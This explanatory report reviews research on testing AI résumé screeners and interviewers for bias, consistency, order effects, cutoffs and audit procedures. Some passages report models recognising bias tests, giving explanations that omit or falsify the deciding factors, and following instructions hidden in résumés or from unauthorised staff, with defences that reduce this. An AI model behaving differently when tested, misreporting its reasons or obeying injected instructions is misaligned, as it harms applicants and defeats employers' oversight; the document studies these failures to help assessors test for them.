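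| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés | Male versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

Even small gaps in scores can change an applicant's chance of advancing. VoxDev reports that if employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, the gaps in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would raise a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

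### Why the name tests disagree

Some of the studies tested different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which aren't asked for a verdict but turn each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Résumés from the right occupation were on average only 0.0437 more similar to the job description than résumés from the wrong one, so even a slight effect of the name might change the order. The 85.1% from Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the gaps were.

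The bias also differs between older and newer models. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained the old bias out, overshot, and then got closer to neutral. That is plausible, but the evidence for the first part of this explanation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, the only model in their sample from before 2024.

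The format of the question can reverse which gender a model favours, even when the model is nominally the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may explain part of the difference. An employer therefore cannot apply a fairness result for scores to shortlisting.

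The context in a prompt also affects test results. Karvonen and Marks started with real résumés from IT workers and prompts that told the model not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all began to favour Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text caused the gap, but it remained after they deleted that language. Their "realistic" prompts typically lacked the detailed job description a real screener would have, so the gaps may not carry over to an actual vacancy, but a test with a plain prompt can still miss bias that appears in a fuller one.

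They also tried to reduce the gaps by changing the open models' internal activity. They located the pattern that distinguishes Black from white candidates, or men from women, and set it to the midpoint between the two groups. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

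In some studies the versions differ by more than a name. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns on each résumé, but also gave the female version phrases such as "people manager" and the male version phrases such as "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more, so the researchers separated the causes by swapping the phrases between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest.

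Models can often recognize a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names, then asked in a separate session what the request had been for. In 89% of cases the model said it was a fairness or bias test. The models ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. When the researchers instead hid the names among applications of varying quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test, so an assessor should use this disguised version.

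Vohra and Ravikiran also planted gaps of known size in some rankings to see whether their method would find them. It reliably found the larger gaps but not the smallest. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one earlier research had reported in charitable aid. In lending and medical triage, they found no gap but could not rule one out.

Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not establish that current models no longer react to names. It is consistent with the result of Karvonen and Marks, who also found hardly any bias with plain prompts. An employer that puts a page about its culture into the prompt should run the test with that page included.

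A gap of zero between groups can also hide a lot of arbitrary treatment. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave different decisions on 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%, but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a net advantage to Black names of only 3 points. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference between Indian surnames that belong to disadvantaged castes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS scored the same weakened IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and they found similar differences in the other direction. With American names, 29 comparisons between groups showed significant differences for Nemotron and none did for the other three models, so a clean result for one model doesn't justify trusting another.

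Removing names probably helps, but other details can still reveal who an applicant is. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges. A nameless résumé is also worth including in the test. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, which a comparison between the groups could have missed. If a model summarises résumés before anyone scores them, the summaries need their own name test, like the one in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which used 320 first names from eight groups.

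### Résumés written by a model

Many applicants now write with the same models that employers use for screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether a model favours résumés it generated itself over equivalent ones written by people or other models. It starts from 2,245 résumés that predate the wide use of generative AI, so people probably wrote them. The paper concludes that models do favour their own writing and that this can distort hiring. If so, applicants who happen to use the same chatbot as the employer have an advantage over those who write without help.

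*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports that Claude and Gemini were not consistently better at judging résumés that their own family of models had generated. This doesn't rule out a preference for their own family's style, because the researchers grouped the pairs by the model that had generated them. If both résumés in a pair have the same style, a preference for that style helps neither.

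An employer can test its screener for self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favor text it wrote itself. It could take 100 résumés written by people, have the screener's model and two others rewrite each one without adding facts, and compare the screener's scores for the originals and the rewrites. Someone must check the rewrites first, because a model may add a skill that would justify a higher score. A rewrite may also deserve a somewhat higher score if it makes real experience easier to find. The clearest sign of self-preference is a larger gain for rewrites by the screener's model than for those by the other two.

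### The same résumé twice

Language models generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the same input should produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answers can still vary. Roy and colleagues therefore ran every résumé 20 times at that setting. Vohra and Ravikiran note that two of the services they used added randomness that they could not turn off.

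An assessor needs to know how much a model's score for the same prompt varies between runs before interpreting any other test. The 23-point gap between Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy would mean little if the score for Pooja Nadar alone moved by 20 points from one run to the next. Keita and colleagues repeated some identical prompts for this reason.

Averaging several runs makes scores steadier. If a résumé's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the average of four runs has a standard deviation of 2. If the assessment averages four runs, the employer has to do the same for real applicants, because otherwise the assessment would describe a steadier system than the one the employer uses.

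### Does it matter who comes first?

When a model compares résumés side by side, the order of the résumés can decide the result. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. These two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the models were most likely to choose the strongest if it came last.

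Other studies find a different pattern. In disguised rankings of four applications, the newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested favoured the application listed first, though only by about a tenth of a place. In *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B tended to choose the first of two strong résumés and the second of two weak ones. So an employer can't correct for order by assuming that one position always has the advantage.

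Yin and colleagues also compared the effects of order and sex. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. The researchers had deliberately picked résumés for which swapping the order changed the answer, so the 92.8% figure indicates how strong the order effect can be between close candidates, not how often order decides a real shortlist.

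Yin and colleagues use an invented example to show that a model that always picks the first of two résumés may still rate one of them higher. The order would do little harm to the employer if it only broke ties. In the example, a model rates résumé A at 5.0 and résumé B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At a temperature of zero, the first résumé always wins, just as it would if the two were equal. A higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first résumé's rating. B then wins 87.5% of the time from first place and 37.5% from second place, or 62.5% overall, which reveals its advantage. In their experiments, one résumé was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival, a preference that order had hidden at a temperature of zero.

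Shuffling the résumés only randomizes which candidate benefits from their order. A better procedure is to run each comparison in both orders and accept the answer only if it stays the same. If it changes, the employer can repeat the comparison many times at a higher temperature or have a person compare the two résumés. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the effect of order, but then the employer has to choose a cutoff.

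### Where to set the cutoff

A score of 70 from one model does not mean the same as a 70 from another, so Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no decisions. They measured the match by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of "yes" résumés that score above the cutoff and the share of "no" résumés that score below it.

| Model | Best-matching cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
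|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

If an employer switched from MiniMax to DeepSeek and kept a cutoff score of 60, its screener would go from being stricter than the model's own yes-or-no decisions to being more lenient. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, no single cutoff reproduces the yes-or-no decisions well, so asking for a score and asking for a yes-or-no decision in effect create different screeners.

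A cutoff that matches the model's own verdicts can still be wrong. MiniMax gave the baseline résumé for a backend engineer an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 with three required qualifications removed and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added. When asked for a yes or no, MiniMax shortlisted all three versions every time, so the missing qualifications lowered its score without changing its verdict. Under the online retailer's pass mark of 60, the weakest version would fail by half a point on average, so it might pass on one run and fail on the next.

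The employer should therefore choose the cutoff by comparing the screener's scores with human judgements of its own applicants. Two experienced engineers could sort 100 real applications into "interview" and "reject" without seeing the scores. The employer could then count how many of the applicants marked "interview" each possible cutoff would reject. It would need to repeat this for each job and whenever it changed the prompt.

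### Do the stated reasons match the decision?

Many screeners give a short explanation with each verdict, which employers may want to keep as a record. But a convincing explanation can omit the factor that decided the verdict. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or sex changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned either. Searching the explanations for signs of discrimination would have missed what the name test easily detected.

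Explanations can also be false. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, some models described two applicants as equally qualified and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which someone without authority pressed the model to reverse a decision. The model reversed its decision in 93 of them, and each time its justification contained a new fault, such as marking a requirement as met when the résumé had no evidence for it. When the decision did not change, 8 of 2,098 justifications (0.4%) contained a new fault.

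An assessor can check each claim in a sample of the screener's explanations against the résumés and count the unsupported ones. This catches invented qualifications, but it cannot prove that a supported reason produced the decision. To find that out, the assessor has to remove the cited qualification from the résumé and see whether the decision changes.

The wording of a model's description can matter even when the facts are right, because the next person in the hiring process may read it. The models that Keita and colleagues tested described the female versions of the résumés with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness. Most of that difference came from phrases the researchers had put into the résumés, so the models were largely repeating the résumés' wording.

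### Instructions from people without authority

A recruiter may ask for an assessment, and a senior administrator may be allowed to waive a requirement, but an applicant may do neither. Ordinary software enforces these limits with user accounts. A language model, however, receives the employer's rules, the recruiter's request and the résumé all as text, so it may follow an instruction from someone who isn't authorized to give it.

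Roy and colleagues used 56 of their résumés to test whether models follow unauthorised instructions. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models followed unauthorised requests from inside the company about 65% of the time. Adding clear rules on who may change what and clearly separating the request from the employer's instructions together reduced this to about 1%. For instructions inside the résumé itself, protections reduced the rate from about 96% to below 6% in the best cases. But Nemotron still complied under one protection that worked for three of the models, so the employer has to test its own combination of model and safeguards.

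The test also has to include legitimate exceptions, because a screener that refused every request would pass a test of security alone but be useless to the administrator. With both protections in place, three of the four models followed every authorised request. Roy and colleagues still advise against relying on the prompt alone. They say the surrounding software should establish who is asking and block actions that person isn't authorised to take. They also want waivers recorded separately from findings that an applicant has the qualification, since both lead to the same shortlist and a later reviewer could not otherwise tell them apart.

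### What clean test résumés leave out

Most of this evidence comes from tidy, artificial résumés. Roy and colleagues had one model write a baseline résumé for each job, and each edit added or removed a clearly defined qualification. Real applicants describe their skills vaguely and leave things out. When *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* repeated its test on anonymised résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points, but the models ranked much the same. An employer should expect a similar drop and include some of its own past applications in the test.

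The results also become outdated quickly. Several of the name tests used models that their developers have since replaced, and even the newest figures come from particular model versions and prompts. The method remains useful, though, and an employer can afford to repeat it when the model changes, because running 15 versions of a résumé 20 times each takes 300 requests per job in each format.

None of these studies tracked how anyone performed in a job. A screener could pass all these tests and still choose poor engineers if the qualifications in the advertisement have little to do with the work. The tests on invented résumés are best run first, because they can eliminate a bad screener in a few days, before the employer spends a year comparing its scores with job performance.

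## Must the people who use the tool be tested with it?

Testing the software alone shows what a recruiter will see on her screen, but what happens to the applicants also depends on what she does next. She may accept the tool's advice, ignore it, or overrule it for some candidates and not others. She may also never open the applications at the bottom of the list, so a screening tool can steer her attention even if she formally makes every decision, as Roy and colleagues point out.

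Suppose a tool recommends 40% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 1. Recruiters then turn down one in ten of the recommended men and three in ten of the recommended women. That leaves 36% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.78, and testing the software alone would not have revealed this. Recruiters can also improve on a biased tool by looking for good candidates it ranked low.

### When people follow biased advice

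In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how closely people follow a biased screener. They recruited 528 Americans through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five invented résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and identify participants who weren't reading the résumés.

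Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two white men and one other candidate, or one white man and two others. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias in favour of white candidates for high-status jobs copied the behaviour of three real models. The table gives the results for those jobs.

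| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were far less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI severely favoured the other group.

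The design made it easy to go along with the AI because the four candidates were equally good, so following its advice never meant choosing a weaker one. A recruiter comparing unequal candidates has better reasons to disagree. The participants were also not professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did no better. The result is most informative about close calls, which are common when hundreds of people apply.

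Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily someone links a race with high or low status. This seemed to help, as they chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and there was no significant change in how closely people followed the AI. An employer shouldn't count on such a test to correct for a biased AI screener.

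### When managers overrule useful advice

People can also err by trusting their own judgement too much. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it, which matters in a job that the typical worker leaves after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues also counted how often each of 445 managers made an "exception", such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed.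 At locations where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, introducing the test lengthened stays by only about 9%.

Managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired the same person in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, a gap that chance could explain.

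Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so some other difference between them could explain the result. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The researchers repeated the analysis on groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also found no sign that managers were accepting lower retention to get faster workers, though they could measure output for only a quarter of hires.

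The finding is convincing for jobs like these, in which people work alone on one repetitive task, but Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be more useful in complex jobs. The finding is also an average, so some of the 445 managers may have been right to overrule the test.

### Three ways to try out the whole process

An employer can first run the tool silently, as the hospitals did with the sepsis model, by keeping its scores from recruiters. This measures the tool's validity, its selection rates and how often its scores conflict with recruiters' judgments. A silent run carries little risk for applicants, though they may have to give up time and personal data for a test that cannot help them. It cannot measure how recruiters would react to the scores.

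Avery, Ip and colleagues came close to this design in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026). They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters scored differently at different times of day, and a good or bad first answer affected how they scored the rest. The AI would also have shortlisted more women, by over 10 percentage points. However, a successful career is not the same as good performance in the advertised job. Recruiters might also have followed the AI's scores only in part if they had seen them.

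To measure the combined effect of tool and recruiter, the employer can randomly assign applicants to the new process or the old one. If enough people take part, any large difference in results must come from the process. The employer can also randomise what recruiters see. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs complete an AI interview, then showed the AI's report to some recruiters and not to others. Each recruiter stayed in one group, so nobody could apply habits learned from the reports when choosing without them. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points,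 so the report probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which sells the interviews.

Random assignment exposes some applicants to a process that may be worse. The employer can limit the harm by keeping the trial small and deciding in advance when to stop it, but a small trial may miss a real difference.

In a staged introduction, the employer starts using the tool at one site or department at a time and compares it with those still waiting. The 15 firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied introduced their test this way. This suits an employer that has already decided to buy the tool. But the sites that go first may differ from the others or may have been improving anyway, so the analysis has to allow for each site's earlier results and trends. Every applicant at an early site is also subject to the tool, with no parallel process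 there to reveal a fault. If the employer finds the fault before moving on, applicants at the remaining sites avoid it.

Silent running is the best first trial because it can rule out a bad tool before it affects anyone's application. A tool that passes still needs one of the other trials.

### A randomised trial of an AI interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested an AI voice agent that interviewed job applicants by phone. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Of 70,884 applications received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers assigned 60% of the eligible applicants to the AI interviewer and 20% to a human one, and let the remaining 20% choose. The AI followed the same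 interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

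The last row is a 17% improvement because the AI interviews produced more offers and more of the people who accepted an offer started work. This benefits a company with vacancies to fill. Those who started were no more likely to stay, as 82% in both groups were still there after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of those hired did not decline.

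Testing the voice agent alone would not have shown what recruiters expected of it or how they used its interviews. They had expected worse results. In a survey, 48% predicted lower retention with the AI and 13% predicted higher. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, but when deciding on an offer they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that reviewing an AI interview also took them about twice as long.

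The experiment changed two things at once, which makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify. Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but with the AI interviews they judged a conversation they had taken no part in. Some of the improvement could come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could also do with two people. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, though the researchers had registered their plan beforehand and the company had no role in the analysis. He considers voice AI best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

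An employer with a few hundred applicants could not repeat this trial. It would need roughly 12,400 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in offers this small.

### Applicants who choose, refuse or drop out

In the Philippine experiment, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, since the AI could interview them at any hour. But 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults disrupted another 7%.

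Other applicants are much less willing. About 75% of the people whom Aka and colleagues invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview never finished it. In the American experiment by Avery and colleagues, compared with requiring no interview, asking applicants to record answers to set questions cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 17 points. The recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete them. A tool can therefore score women generously and still leave an employer with fewer women to hire. To detect this, the employer has to measure results as a share of everyone invited, as Jabarian and Henkel did, and not only of those who finish.

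When applicants can choose between the AI and a person, an employer might start to treat the choice as a sign of ability. In the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which treating the choice this way leaves weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would. An employer can avoid the problem by hiding the applicant's choice from whoever makes the decision.

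### Applicants with disabilities

An excellent engineer who is blind may fail a coding exercise because her screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, cannot find the "run" button. Her score then reflects the exercise's design rather than her engineering skill. An accessibility test looks for such barriers before real applicants encounter them.

Automated checks can find some faults, such as buttons without labels, but in the main part of the test, disabled people go through the whole process, from the invitation to the result. They should include people who use a screen reader or only a keyboard, people who are deaf or stammer, and people with dyslexia or limited use of their hands. The assessor records where each person gets stuck, whether a time limit cuts them off, and whether speech recognition transcribes them correctly. A voice agent that fails 7% of the time on average could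 fail far more often for people who stammer.

The assessor should then ask for an adjustment, such as extra time or a human interviewer, to see whether anyone responds before the deadline. The adjustment also has to lead to a fair comparison. If the software scores speed, an applicant given extra time may finish the exercise and still lose points for being slow. Gerchick and Akselrod want auditors to consult the people a tool will affect. They also advise employers to avoid AI-analysed interviews and personality tests altogether because of the risk of discrimination, which gives an employer that uses them anyway even more need for this test.

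Group statistics rarely reveal these barriers. Suppose 60 of the online retailer's 600 applicants are disabled, and five of those are blind. The exercise doesn't work with a screen reader, so all five fail, while everyone else passes at the usual rate of one in six. Nine of the 60 disabled applicants pass (15%), compared with 90 of the other 540 (16.7%). The impact ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8 even though no blind person can get the job.

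One blind tester who cannot press the button is better evidence than years of selection rates. Looking at blind applicants separately doesn't help much. Even with a fair exercise, there is a 40% chance that all five would fail, and the chance of every blind applicant failing drops below 5% only with 17 or more. Many applicants also don't disclose a disability, and those who give up halfway may never receive a score.

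The résumé itself can also lead to discrimination. Early studies found that ChatGPT showed disability bias when sorting résumés, but the studies were small, and some used a single résumé (University of Washington, 2024). An assessor can check a current model for this bias much as in a name test, by adding an award from a disability organisation to one of two otherwise identical résumés.

### Is human review a safeguard?

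Employers often rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This is reasonable, since a person can recognise an unusual career that the software misreads and can answer for the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports two studies in which having a manager review an AI rejection improved people's reactions to the organisation. This is evidence that review makes rejections more acceptable, but not that it makes them more accurate.

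The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. The volunteers in the résumé experiment mostly reproduced the AI's bias, and the managers at the 15 firms made worse hires when they departed from the test. These results are consistent, because whether people should follow advice depends on how good it is. Research in other fields doesn't provide a simple rule either. Jabarian and Henkel cite findings that people give AI predictions too little weight in radiology and that judges often override algorithmic recommendations.

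Human review is a safeguard if reviewers overrule the tool mainly when it is wrong, and the override rate alone does not show whether they do. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice on 150 of 1,000 applications, and recruiters overrule it 100 times. If they do so at random, they will correct about 15 mistakes and create about 85 new ones, raising the total to about 220. If 60 of the 100 are real mistakes, the total falls to 130. The employer would report a 10% override rate in either case.

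To find out, the employer can have experienced staff judge a sample of past applications without seeing the tool's advice. It then gives its recruiters the same applications with the advice attached, including some from strong candidates marked "reject", and counts how many of the tool's errors they catch and how much of its sound advice they overturn. Recruiters without the tool, and the tool without recruiters, should assess the same sample. Otherwise the employer cannot tell whether the combination is better than either alone. Aka and colleagues, for example, showed that recruiters chose better with the AI's report, but did not show whether the AI would have done as well without them.

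Measuring each step separately also helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) does this for gender at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company whose software suggests candidates before recruiters run their own search. The study examines the software's list, the recruiters' choices from it, and the people they add afterwards, so it can show at which step a gap between men and women appears. Jobindex does not know who was hired, so the study cannot compare the quality of the choices.

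In live use, the employer should log whether recruiters open the low-ranked applications and how long they spend on them. A recruiter who confirms 200 rejections in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. The test should match the workload of live use, since a recruiter who catches most of the planted faults on a quiet afternoon may miss them with 600 applications waiting.

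## Who carries out the assessment, and by what procedure?

An employer and its vendor need each other's help to run all the tests described so far. In the example of the online retailer's coding exercise, the vendor holds the model, the training data and the records of earlier versions, so only the vendor can remove one indicator and see whether the predictions get worse. The retailer knows what its engineers do, which candidates its interviewers liked and how its hires turned out. Gray and Rice (2026), in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, write that contracts and technical barriers often keep vendors from getting such data. Vendors therefore generally test on pooled, public or synthetic data.

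Finding out whether scores predict performance takes planning, because someone has to match each new engineer's performance with her score and with the version of the model that produced it. If the vendor returns only "pass" or "fail", or replaces the model in the fourth month without telling anyone, a year of performance data may not be enough to find out. Often the vendor's grader runs on a third company's language model, and then neither the vendor nor the retailer can inspect the data that model was trained on.

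### Five procedures compared

Published procedures differ mainly in who carries out the assessment and how much the assessor can see. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit by the company that builds the system. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) lists what a technical auditor should examine in hiring software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by staff of the American auditing firm BABL AI, draws on financial auditing. *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is written for employers that buy a tool. Gray and Rice divide the duties between vendor and employer.

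| Procedure | Who does the work | What they can see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit (Raji and colleagues) | A separate team at the company building the system | Data, code and unfinished versions | A report to management before launch |
| Recruitment audit (Kazim and colleagues) | A technical auditor, internal or external | Anything from outputs alone to the full model | Findings on bias, transparency, robustness and privacy |
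| Criterion audit (BABL AI staff) | An independent outside firm | Mostly the vendor's documents and demonstrations | A published pass or fail on each criterion |
| UK guide | The employer, with its supplier | The supplier's evidence, then a pilot | Decisions to buy and to go live |
| Future of Privacy Forum guide | Vendor and employer separately | The vendor sees the system, the employer its own use of it | Tests and impact assessments by both |

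### An audit inside the company that builds the tool

Outside auditors tend to arrive after a product has already affected people. Employees can examine it while it is still unfinished, and their findings can persuade the company to abandon it. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, divide such an audit into five stages. For the vendor of the coding exercise, they would go roughly like this:

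1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the exercise is for, which of the company's principles apply to it, and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and who will use it or be subject to it, and interview some of these people about what could go wrong.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that describe the data, the model and the design decisions. Missing documents are a finding in themselves.
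4. **Testing.** They try to make the grader fail, for example with correct code in an unusual style, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company had promised, agree on repairs with the product team, and write the report on which managers base the decision to launch.

Several of these tools come from aviation and medicine. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a design could fail, and the consequences, before it is built. Makers of medical devices must keep a design history file, which records every stage of development so that an outsider can trace a fault to the decision behind it. Raji and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no checklists encourage box-ticking. An open question such as "How did you choose the pass mark?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Did you consider the pass mark?"

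External auditors can sometimes see more than a model's outputs, contrary to what Raji and colleagues write. The Northeastern University team read pymetrics' source code because pymetrics agreed to let them. The weakness of internal auditors is that they report mainly to colleagues, who may have promised customers a launch date. They also audit against the company's own principles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. Even with good access to the product, internal auditors can't see how a particular employer will use it.

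### What a technical auditor examines

Kazim and colleagues describe an audit of a system's data, model and development process. The auditor searches the data for protected characteristics, or details that stand in for them, and uses the outputs to compare how well the system performs for different groups. She checks the model for overfitting, which means that it has learned the quirks of its training data and will do worse on new applicants. She also asks why the developers used each feature and when they tested for adverse impact. She considers bias, transparency, robustness and privacy in all three areas, and fixing a problem with one can create a problem with another. For instance, deleting data on race protects privacy but makes it harder to test for racial bias.

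Some of the bias measures they list can't be calculated from selection rates alone. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men take the retailer's exercise, and experienced engineers judge 50 of each good enough for an interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants who pass | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Weak applicants who pass | 13 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| All who pass | 48 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

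The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet a good woman is less likely to pass than a good man. The equal opportunity difference, which compares only the good applicants, is 10 percentage points. The average odds difference, another measure on the list, is the mean of the gaps among good and weak applicants. Here those gaps are −10 and +10 points, so the mean is zero even though both groups have a gap. An auditor should therefore report the two gaps separately. Calculating either one requires the engineers' judgements, which is another reason why a vendor can't do the whole job.

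The access an assessor needs depends on the test. Kazim and colleagues recommend extensive access for recruitment tools, because audits from the outside are less accurate and less detailed. Such access makes sense for checking training data or finding the cause of a gap. But name-substitution tests and repeated scoring need only an account, so a buyer without access to the code can still test a good deal. Two subscriptions were enough for the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal to find serious faults.

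Kazim and colleagues consider simple filters early in hiring to be low-risk and want closer inspection of tools that choose people for final interviews. Gray and Rice argue more convincingly that an early screen can decide the outcome for most applicants because it removes them before anyone looks at their applications. Scrutiny should depend on how many good applicants a tool could wrongly reject, and early filters often process the most people.

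### Auditing software like company accounts

A financial auditor does not usually keep a company's books. She checks whether the company's own statements are accurate and follow accepted rules, then gives an opinion that investors can use. BABL AI's staff apply this idea to software in what they call a criterion audit. The auditor first breaks a law or standard into conditions that evidence can clearly satisfy or fail. The audit then has five steps:

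1. **Target scoping.** The auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Documentation submission.** The vendor submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. **Evidence verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, perhaps by watching the vendor repeat a calculation.
4. **Publication.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
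5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

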